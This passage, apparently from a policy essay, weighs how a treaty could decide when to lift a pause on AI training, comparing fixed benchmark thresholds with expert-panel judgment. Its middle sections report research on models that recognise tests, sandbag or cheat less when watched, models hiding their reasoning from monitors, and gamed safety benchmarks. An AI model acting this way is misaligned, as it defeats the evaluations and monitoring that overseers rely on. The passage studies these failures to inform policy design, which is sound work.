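In Kaplow's analysis, what matters is how often people act with the law in mind, which may be every day even if officials rarely have to apply it. A clear rule may lead thousands of people to comply without a single dispute. The break-even example therefore does not necessarily favour a standard for lifting a pause, even though states would do so only once or a few times. During a pause, laboratories and the governments that fund them would keep choosing which safety problems to work on. If they knew exactly what would allow training to resume, they could choose accordingly. If the test were used for one formal decision and 49 choices of research project, the totals in the example would again be 150 for the rule and 510 for the standard.

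A published target of this kind could resemble the list of unsolved problems that Finke considers. It would steer work usefully only if solving those problems lowered the risk. Otherwise, a clear target would draw researchers away from better projects and give companies something to game.

Some standards are fairly easy to predict. Korobkin compares two possible standards for a manufacturer that wants to put a by-product in a landfill near a residential area. If the law allows whatever is reasonable, the manufacturer will probably have to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. If it allows whatever others in the business do, the manufacturer can easily find out what is permitted. A resumption test based on the industry's best safety practice would be similarly easy to predict, but a handful of companies would be setting the standard that regulators later used to judge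 them.

Companies can also influence a standard by what they do before the regulator decides. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, model a regulator that wants banks to hold more capital if the public benefit exceeds the banks' costs. Each bank knows its own costs, but the regulator does not. The regulator can set a requirement in advance, or it can announce a general duty of care, watch how much capital the banks choose to hold, and then set the requirement. If there are many small banks, what the regulator learns from watching them can often justify the cost to banks that guessed wrong and have to adjust.

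A single large bank has a reason to mislead. Suppose extra capital is worth 10 units to the public, and the bank could provide it for 4 now or for 12 later, when it would have to undo earlier choices. If the bank does nothing at first, the regulator no longer gains by insisting, because the cost of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10. A bank that foresees this will do nothing. If the regulator had fixed the requirement at the outset and kept to it, the bank would have complied at a cost of 4.

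Advanced AI has few developers, and each is large relative to the market. Under a vague resumption test, a company could neglect safeguards during the pause and then plead that adding them would take years. But the bank succeeds with this tactic only because the regulator would rather give in than insist. A panel that believes a catastrophe would do hundreds of times more harm than resuming would do good has strong reason to keep the halt in place. The tactic would work better on governments that are afraid of losing a race. Those governments might also abandon a rule, whereas Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator enforces whatever rule it announces.

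In Kotowski and colleagues' model, companies have private information only about costs. An AI company may also know things about the danger itself, such as failures in its own tests that it has not reported. Under a fixed test, evaluators would learn only what the test required them to measure, whereas a panel with the right to investigate inside the company could follow up anything suspicious. Kotowski and colleagues find that a standard is more attractive when the regulator is very uncertain about the right requirement, because there is more to learn from what companies do. In AI that uncertainty is large, but so is each company's power to exploit it, and their model doesn't settle which matters more.

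Rules also limit what officials can do, which is part of the AI Futures Project's case for compute caps. Kaplow mostly leaves this subject to legal philosophers such as Frederick Schauer.

### When there may be no second case

Kaplow mainly analyses laws that punish people after they have caused harm. A company weighs the likely penalty when deciding whether to take care. Such laws fail to deter if the harm is too large for the company to pay for, as Kotowski and colleagues note about banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. After an AI catastrophe of the kind that Scher and colleagues fear, there might be no court left to impose a penalty, so prevention has to rely entirely on the decision to allow training.

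Kaplow says the analysis must change for licences and other decisions about future conduct. It may then matter less whether lawmakers settle the content of the law early or late, because a final decision comes before the conduct either way. Precision in the individual decision matters more, because the outcome directly determines what happens next. A court would waste money by commissioning many expert studies for an ordinary dispute over a small accident, but even very expensive studies could be worthwhile for a decision to lift a pause. Settling the content early still matters for what people do before the decision, such as choosing safety research or buying chips because they expect training to resume soon.

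Irreversible loss also makes averages misleading. An average loss of 12 units per use could mean losing 12 units every time or a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 12,000. A regulator that deals with many small risks can treat these as the same. But if the rare loss is human extinction, nobody is left to benefit from the uses that avoided a loss. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If inspectors approved fifty training runs, each with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 5%. A limit that seems strict for one treaty-level decision would be too loose for run-by-run approvals unless the parties also capped the total risk.

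It is also dangerous to rely on experience to define a standard. Judges and landlords get a clearer idea of what "habitable" means after several disputes over unheated apartments, but a panel that wrongly allowed the first dangerous training run might never hear a second case. The panel could learn from smaller runs and near misses, but only if these show what would happen in larger runs. A rule has the same weakness if its threshold was chosen from experience with weaker systems.

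Fast-moving science also raises the cost of a rule. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth fitting one year and cheap enough the next. A rule that excuses manufacturers from fitting it is wrong by the second year, and lawmakers have to pay to change it. A standard that requires every precaution worth its cost needs no amendment. In the break-even example, fifty uses of a rule cost 150 units if the rule lasts throughout. If new discoveries force the drafters to start again after every ten uses, they pay the 100-unit drafting cost five times and the total rises to 550, which is more than the 510 the standard costs.

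Kaplow replies that legislators and agencies do revise detailed rules, often quickly, as with taxes and pollution. A rule that may change gives less guidance than a permanent one but can still be useful in the meantime. A panel applying a standard can change its mind about what is acceptable without any formal amendment, which makes its decisions harder for laboratories to predict. How much Kaplow's reply helps depends on whether the parties can agree on a revision, and under the MIRI draft either the United States or China could veto one.

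## What can a benchmark score prove about safety?

Suppose a treaty allowed training to resume once a model completed 1,000 agreed tasks without a dangerous answer. American and Chinese evaluators could each run the tasks on the same model with the same scoring program. If their results differed, they could compare the answers one by one until they found out why. Neither government would have to trust the other's experts, and neither could quietly change the passing mark after seeing the results, because the treaty would set it. Rival governments couldn't check a panel's judgment that risk is "acceptable" in this way.

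Outsiders already rerun benchmarks. In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI models repair real software, tested the current models themselves. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed results that did not come from the AI companies. Public tasks have also let critics find many faults in the benchmark itself.

But a correct score can still be weak evidence of safety. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats a safety evaluation like any other experiment and asks what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. The 1,000 clean answers support only a modest claim.

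### How many clean trials are enough?

Let *p* be a system's true failure rate. The chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, so it solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For large *n*, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean trials are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a system that handles a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day, which is tolerable for spelling mistakes but not for attempts to escape human control.

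Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish the reliability such software needs. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also found that models that extrapolate from the faults programmers have already fixed didn't reduce the testing enough.

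They also did not accept the assumption that separately written programs, run side by side as another shortcut, will fail independently. AI developers make a similar assumption when they use one model to monitor another, a practice that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls typical in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If a model and its monitor each fail in 1% of cases, independently, both will fail in 1 case in 10,000. If they have the same blind spots, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both could fail in 1 case in 100. About 300 trials without a joint failure would be enough to rule out the higher rate, but confirming the lower one would again take about 30,000.

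The trials must also be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of 300 questions may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test, including who does the testing. In Finke's example, a safeguard that had held up against invited testers failed within days once the public could try to break it. A resumption test would have to extrapolate further, from models that evaluators can test to more capable ones that nobody has trained.

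### Trying until it passes

If an unsafe system passes a test by luck 5% of the time, the chance of at least one pass is 40% in 10 tries and 64% in 20. A developer could get 20 tries without openly resubmitting the same model by submitting slightly different versions of it. Ten companies submitting two models each would also add up to 20 tries.

Repeated attempts make a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Lowering a 10% chance that training is unsafe to 0.1% requires evidence that is 111 times as likely if training is safe as if it is unsafe. Suppose every safe system passes the test and an unsafe one has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. A pass on the first attempt is 20 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, which lowers the 10% to about 0.55%. If the system had ten independent attempts and passed at least once, the ratio is 2.5, and the probability falls only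 to about 4.3%.

A treaty could cap the number of attempts or have evaluators record them all. It could also require two passes in a row on fresh tasks. An unsafe system would then pass by luck once in 400 attempts, and would have just under a 5% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. This rule would also cause more false holds, since a safe system that passes 90% of the time would pass twice in a row only 81% of the time. Repetition helps only against luck, because a system that passes by having learned the tasks will pass again.

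The same arithmetic favours people trying to misuse a system. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single attack defeats GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made fifty would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. Drafters who wrote "below 2%" into a test would need to specify how many attempts the 2% covers.

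### Is it a test of safety?

Nobody can measure safety directly, so evaluators have to choose tasks that stand in for it. A score's construct validity is the degree to which it is evidence for claims about the thing it is supposed to represent. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found at least one weakness in almost every article. About a fifth never defined what they were measuring. Almost half of the definitions given were contested, and alignment benchmarks often had this problem with concepts such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

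When two reviewers assessed the same article, they agreed only moderately, and just 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the exact percentages may not carry over to safety tests. But some of the faults are easy to see in individual cases. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam for students without calculators. The examiners choose convenient numbers, so a model could do well on the exam and still struggle with large numbers.

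Psychologists have two standard checks for such problems. Tests of the same trait should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), and these should differ from rankings from tests of other traits (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example that if several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

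Some safety benchmarks look poor on the first check. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four of them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. The three with the widest coverage ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task a model completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. AgentHarm gives a model credit for not completing a harmful task, whatever the reason, so a model may score well partly because it isn't competent enough to finish. Wang and colleagues don't call any of the benchmarks invalid, since each tests a different behaviour. But if a treaty asked for "a high safety score", whether a model qualified would depend on which benchmark the drafters chose.

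Other safety benchmarks overlap so much that running several reveals little more than running one. At AISI, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. None of these is very close to what Scher and colleagues fear, a system that humans can't control. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) has the same limitation. It combines five evaluations of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index is useful to a business choosing a chatbot, and Artificial Analysis presents it as a first step, but a perfect score would be little evidence that a much more capable successor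 would stay under control.

A university can check whether its entrance exam works by following students until they graduate. Evaluators can't check a safety score against AI catastrophes in the same way, because there is no record of any and the test is meant to prevent them. They have to validate the score against smaller failures and hope that the same causes produce catastrophes.

### When the score becomes a target

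A valid score can also lose its validity once something depends on it. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tended to collapse when governments used them to control the economy. This was the origin of Goodhart's law, which has four commonly distinguished variants:

- *Regressional:* choosing the highest scorers means choosing partly for luck, as with the unsafe system that passes on its tenth try.
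- *Extremal:* a relationship that held over the usual range breaks down outside it. A score that tracked safety in weak models may not do so in much stronger ones.
- *Causal:* the score and safety rise together only because something else raises both. Careful developers may produce safer models that also refuse more harmful requests, but a careless developer who trains a model to refuse does not become careful.
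- *Adversarial:* somebody who wants to pass exploits the difference between the score and the goal.

Wang and colleagues found an unusually clear way to game a safety benchmark. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks they used, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each record is unsafe. The official score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has perfect recall, and its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, here 52.7%. Its F1 is therefore 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On an alternative measure, balanced accuracy, the program scores 0.5, no better than guessing. The treaty's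 drafters could require balanced accuracy instead, but only if they noticed the problem before the treaty took effect.

A developer might also pass a safety test by making the model more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of several dozen models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Results on many of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with this score. For one test of alignment with human preferences, the correlation was 79%. By comparison, the correlation is 82% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that measure much the same thing. If a resumption test used a safety score like that, the easiest way to pass would be to make the model more capable, which the pause was supposed to prevent.

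Later results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take unsafe actions, found only a weak correlation with general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable models and the most inclined to act unsafely, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also capable but much less inclined to do so. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation could depend on the scoring method. On R-Judge, general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy but only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model judged correctly. In fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

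So drafters would have to check whether each safety score tracks capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A score assigned by coin flips, for example, would be uncorrelated with capability and wouldn't measure safety.

### How long a benchmark lasts

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct faults in the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the benchmark was close to saturation, where the best systems score too near the practical maximum for the test to separate them. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that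 one of its models often failed. Of these, at least 59.4% had serious flaws, most often tests that rejected correct solutions.

Some passes were also suspect because of contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or answers during training. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. A model that had memorised the answers might therefore have met a 95% threshold that a model that was only good at writing software could not. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026, and the research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

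OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. One method found 200 broken tasks and another found 249. Since 80.3% is 587 tasks, the top scorer must have passed at least 56 broken tasks even if only 200 are broken.

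These two benchmarks measure coding ability, not safety, but a resumption test might include limits on dangerous abilities, and tests of those abilities also become outdated. In July, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that models were outpacing the benchmarks for hacking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) notes that several of the most-cited benchmarks for AI agents needed substantial correction after independent audits, and treats this as a sign of a maturing field. That seems right for researchers, who can switch to a better test whenever they like. But states that had written SWE-bench Verified into a treaty when it appeared would have needed a replacement within 18 months and another soon afterwards.

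### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models now do something like what a student does when behaving better because the examiner is watching. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* defines evaluation awareness as a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model with this ability might deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous capabilities (sandbagging) or appear more cooperative than it is.

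Models can learn to reason about being evaluated without developers teaching them to. Researchers at OpenAI found that such reasoning increased during ordinary training to improve the abilities of o3 and later models. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. Anthropic scans the internal workings of its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found these signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, cheema objects that Anthropic publishes almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model's behaviour look better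 or worse, or by how much.

It matters whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use, and the evidence goes both ways. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, which would tend to cause false holds, where training stays halted even though it could safely resume. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse.

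peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a change that could cause a false resumption. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time. After peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It fits with Hsu and Arnesen's result, though, because the added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than other models across peralice's whole benchmark, yet seemed about as willing as Opus 5.5 to exploit a flawed task that nobody had designed as a trap. A low cheating score there may mostly reflect an ability to spot traps.

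Evaluators can sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test by reading its written reasoning, but this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report from December, tracks the properties that make it possible to catch a model misbehaving. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. According to AISI, recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so. If an older and a newer model get the same clean score, evaluators might know much less about how the newer one got it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

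### What the remedies leave unsolved

Evaluators can keep the tasks secret, as Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of training data. But a rival government can't check tasks it has never seen, which removes much of the appeal of using scores. The evaluators could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the tasks beforehand and release the tasks after the decision to prove that nobody had changed them, but each set could then be used for only one decision. Secret tasks can also be badly designed, and their flaws may last longer because fewer people see them. Three reviewers checked each task in SWE-bench Verified and still missed flaws.

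Independent testers can stop a company from running a test twenty times and reporting the best result. The statistical methods of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues can also help them detect simple forms of sandbagging, or notice that a company has swapped the model behind its online service. But if the benchmark is invalid, their scores will be too. Testers may also lack computing power. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, an account of a July meeting of researchers and officials, lists among the field's weaknesses that evaluators run tests with a fraction of the computing power models get in real use, so they may miss abilities that users later find.

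To check whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, evaluators can compare test results with records of ordinary use, as OpenAI has begun to do. Models from before the halt would presumably stay in service during a pause, so evaluators would still have such records. But the records would not cover a model that does not exist yet, or situations that almost never arise in ordinary work, such as a real opportunity to escape control.

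Evaluators can also write new tasks for every round. This limits memorisation, but a pass mark of 99% sets the same standard each time only if the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones. Agencies that set exams for people try out questions in advance to estimate how hard each one is. AI evaluators could do the same with existing models, though a task that is hard for today's models may be easy for a new kind of system, or hard for a different reason. Somebody would have to decide whether the old and new tasks were equivalent, and a government that disliked the result could dispute that decision as it would dispute an expert panel's finding.

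## How accurate is expert judgment on questions like this?

Psychologists have compared expert predictions with outcomes since at least the 1950s, and simple formulas have often predicted outcomes more accurately than the experts did. The fragility of these benchmarks is therefore not enough reason to leave the decision to experts.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted things like academic success or whether a patient would become violent. Statistical formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) analysed 136 studies of this kind and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. According to *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009),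 the formulas did better in 63 of those studies and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65.

Formulas gain a lot from being consistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment from 1970 in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. The experimenter fitted a formula to each clinician's own judgments and applied it to new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because the clinicians didn't apply their own reasoning consistently.

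Experts also disagree with each other. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes a study in which 208 American federal judges were given the same cases. The average sentence was seven years, but two judges picked at random differed by 3.5 years according to the Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, or by four years as Kahneman told UBS. At an insurance company, underwriters pricing identical policies had a median difference of 55%. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that 828 executives typically expected experts to differ by 10%. Governments that appoint a panel may similarly overestimate how much its members would agree.

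A resumption panel would be forecasting events, which experts have found even harder than diagnosis. Philip Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a program that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of analysis and doubted themselves did better than those who applied one big idea to everything. Qualifications and access to classified information made no difference, though a government would probably look for both when choosing panel members.

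### Neither method has a track record

These results don't show that a treaty should use a number. A bank can fit a formula for loans because it knows which past borrowers defaulted. Kahneman and Klein list what such a formula requires: the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions unlikely to change in ways that make the formula obsolete. For a resumption test, only the cost is easy to justify. Nobody has records of how past AI pauses turned out from which to calculate a safe score. The drafters would have to choose the threshold by judgment, so it would lack most of what made the formulas in the 136 studies accurate.

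Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the flaws of intuitive judgment and Klein its successes, and they were surprised by how much they agreed. They concluded that experts develop skilled intuition only where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues, and where they can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts lack such cues and feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

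The first decision to lift an AI pause would meet neither condition, and later decisions could give misleading feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. If an expert panel kept a halt in place, it would never find out whether training would have been safe. If it approved training that had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would probably see no catastrophe, and the members might conclude that their judgment was good.

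The panel members' confidence wouldn't show whether their judgments were accurate. People feel sure when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy, and a professional who is skilled at one task often feels just as sure about another. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing fraud. AI specialists may be good judges of whether a company ran an evaluation properly or whether its security would stop a known attack, since they can learn from previous attempts. Real experts can also often recognise that a case is unlike any they have seen, which would be valuable when a new kind of AI system met a threshold designed for older ones. But if the treaty set a limit on the probability of catastrophe, the panel would have to estimate that probability, which is probably the task its members would be worst at.

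### The forecasting record on AI

The best-known attempt to get such numbers is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which 169 people estimated the risk of global catastrophes. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median estimates for AI:

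| Group | AI kills over 10% of humans within five years, by 2100 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 humans, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| About 30 AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| 16 best-scoring superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| 5 best-scoring AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so the organisers scored people on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. The best-scoring experts were far less worried than experts in general. But there were only five, and it is unclear whether people who are good at predicting what others think are also good at judging AI.

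Suppose a treaty allowed training to resume if the median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 was below 1%. The superforecasters and the five best-scoring experts would have approved, but the AI experts would have refused. If the threshold had applied to the risk of 10% of humanity dying, every group would have refused. This is only an illustration, because the participants were estimating the total risk from AI rather than the risk from ending a pause. Estimates also depend on the conditions in the question. The superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had given a median extinction risk of 0.225% in the tournament, but they gave 1% when the survey asked them to assume that AI able to substitute fully for human labour had arrived by 2070.

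Four months of discussion, with payment for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the two sides together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, as people might when any embarrassing feedback is decades away. The people most worried about AI were particularly extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. The format may also have contributed to the lack of agreement. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, doubted that written comments were enough for such complex topics and had wanted to set up calls.

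The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on 38 of the short-term questions that now have answers. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. This is some reason to listen to AI experts about the speed of progress, although four questions are not many. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a program that extended the current trend.

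The institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a government couldn't settle the dispute about extinction by appointing whoever had been most accurate so far. Superforecasters' earlier record is not much help either. As AI Impacts explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, that record comes mostly from geopolitical questions less than a year ahead, chosen so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. Researchers would need to know the outcomes of several hundred of someone's 0.1% forecasts to find out whether they should have been 1%.

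Forecasts made in 2026 have also dated quickly. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had reached 3.1 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

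The experts answered fairly quickly, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys of the same panel, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A treaty panel would have much longer and could inspect confidential evidence. But more evidence may not produce agreement if people disagree about what it means. METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters to find out where they disagreed most. Its report, *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), describes "significant disagreement" over the implications of tests that measure how well AI can do AI research.

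### Nine experts and a limit of 1%

Imagine a panel of nine people who must say how likely it is that resuming training would cause a catastrophe. Training may resume if their combined estimate is below 1%. They answer:

0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 20%.

The median is the fifth value, 0.5%, so training may resume. The mean is 39.96% divided by nine, or about 4.4%, so the halt continues. Both methods use the same nine opinions, and the treaty might easily have used the phrase "the panel's estimate" without specifying the median or the mean.

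Changing one or two members can also change the verdict:

| Panel | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Original nine | 0.5% (resume) | 4.4% (hold) |
| The member at 0.3% gives way to one at 3% | 2% (hold) | 4.7% (hold) |
| The members at 12% and 20% give way to two at 0.2% | 0.2% (resume) | 0.93% (resume) |

If governments think each member is equally likely to be right, the overall probability of catastrophe is the mean of the members' estimates. They should not ignore the member who says 20% just because most of the others disagree, especially when a catastrophe would be hundreds of times worse than a delay. If they think instead that very high estimates are usually mistakes, the median protects them from one person's mistake. In the tournament, median forecasts were more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But that result was for short-term questions and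 doesn't show that the median is best for rare disasters.

If the decision uses the mean of the nine estimates, a single member can keep the halt in place by estimating 9% or more, because that alone brings the mean to at least 1%. If it uses the median, any five members who estimate less than 1% can end the halt, even if the other four are certain of catastrophe.

### Who gets appointed

Whoever chooses the members may therefore decide the outcome without meaning to. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the institute's announcement quoted these figures from the full report, and one added that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried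 about AI or unusually willing to consider strange ideas. A panel limited to people whom AI companies trust with confidential information could be skewed the other way.

Adding members to a panel helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of members' errors has a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine members are equivalent to 1.8 independent experts, and a hundred to slightly less than two. AI specialists read the same papers and often each other's forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks prominent forecasters and finds that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They may all have been responding sensibly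 to the same news, but a panel that met in late 2025 could have reached a different verdict from the same panel a few months later.

Conflicts of interest can push several members in the same direction. Many of the people who know most about advanced models work for the companies that build them, and others depend on those companies for grants, computing power or access to models. Employees with shares could gain a great deal if training resumed. Not all employees play down the danger, though. More than 1,200 people working at AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on pacing. Other people could benefit financially from a longer halt, such as inspectors whose jobs would end with it or safety researchers whose funding depends on the danger seeming serious.

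Excluding everyone with ties to a developer would deprive the panel of much of its knowledge of unreleased models. The panel could hear from these people without giving them a vote, a choice drug regulators also face with their advisory committees. If they do vote, the rule for combining estimates determines whose bias matters most. In the second panel in the table, the median is 2% because one member said 2%. If bias led that member to say 0.9% instead, training could resume under the median, while the mean would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. Under the mean, a government that wanted to prolong the halt would need to appoint only one person who would reliably say 9%.

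## Can expert judgment be made more disciplined?

The nine members of the imaginary panel each gave a single number. Nobody had made sure they were answering the same question, asked for their reasons, or tested whether they were any good at estimating probabilities. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probability estimates from experts, and often for scoring and combining them. The organisers write precise questions, and each expert answers them alone. The experts then see each other's answers, discuss the differences and revise their own. The organisers combine the revised answers by a rule they chose beforehand, and keep a written record of the estimates and reasons. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues add that outsiders should be able to repeat the procedure and that there should be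 some way to check the experts against reality.

Asking precise questions could by itself remove some of the disagreement. Two members who gave 0.5% and 12% might have had different catastrophes, dates or sizes of training run in mind. Finke suggests specifying a period and a comparison, so the organisers could ask how likely an AI system is to kill more than a million people within ten years if states raise the compute cap to 10²⁵ FLOP, and how likely if they keep the current cap.

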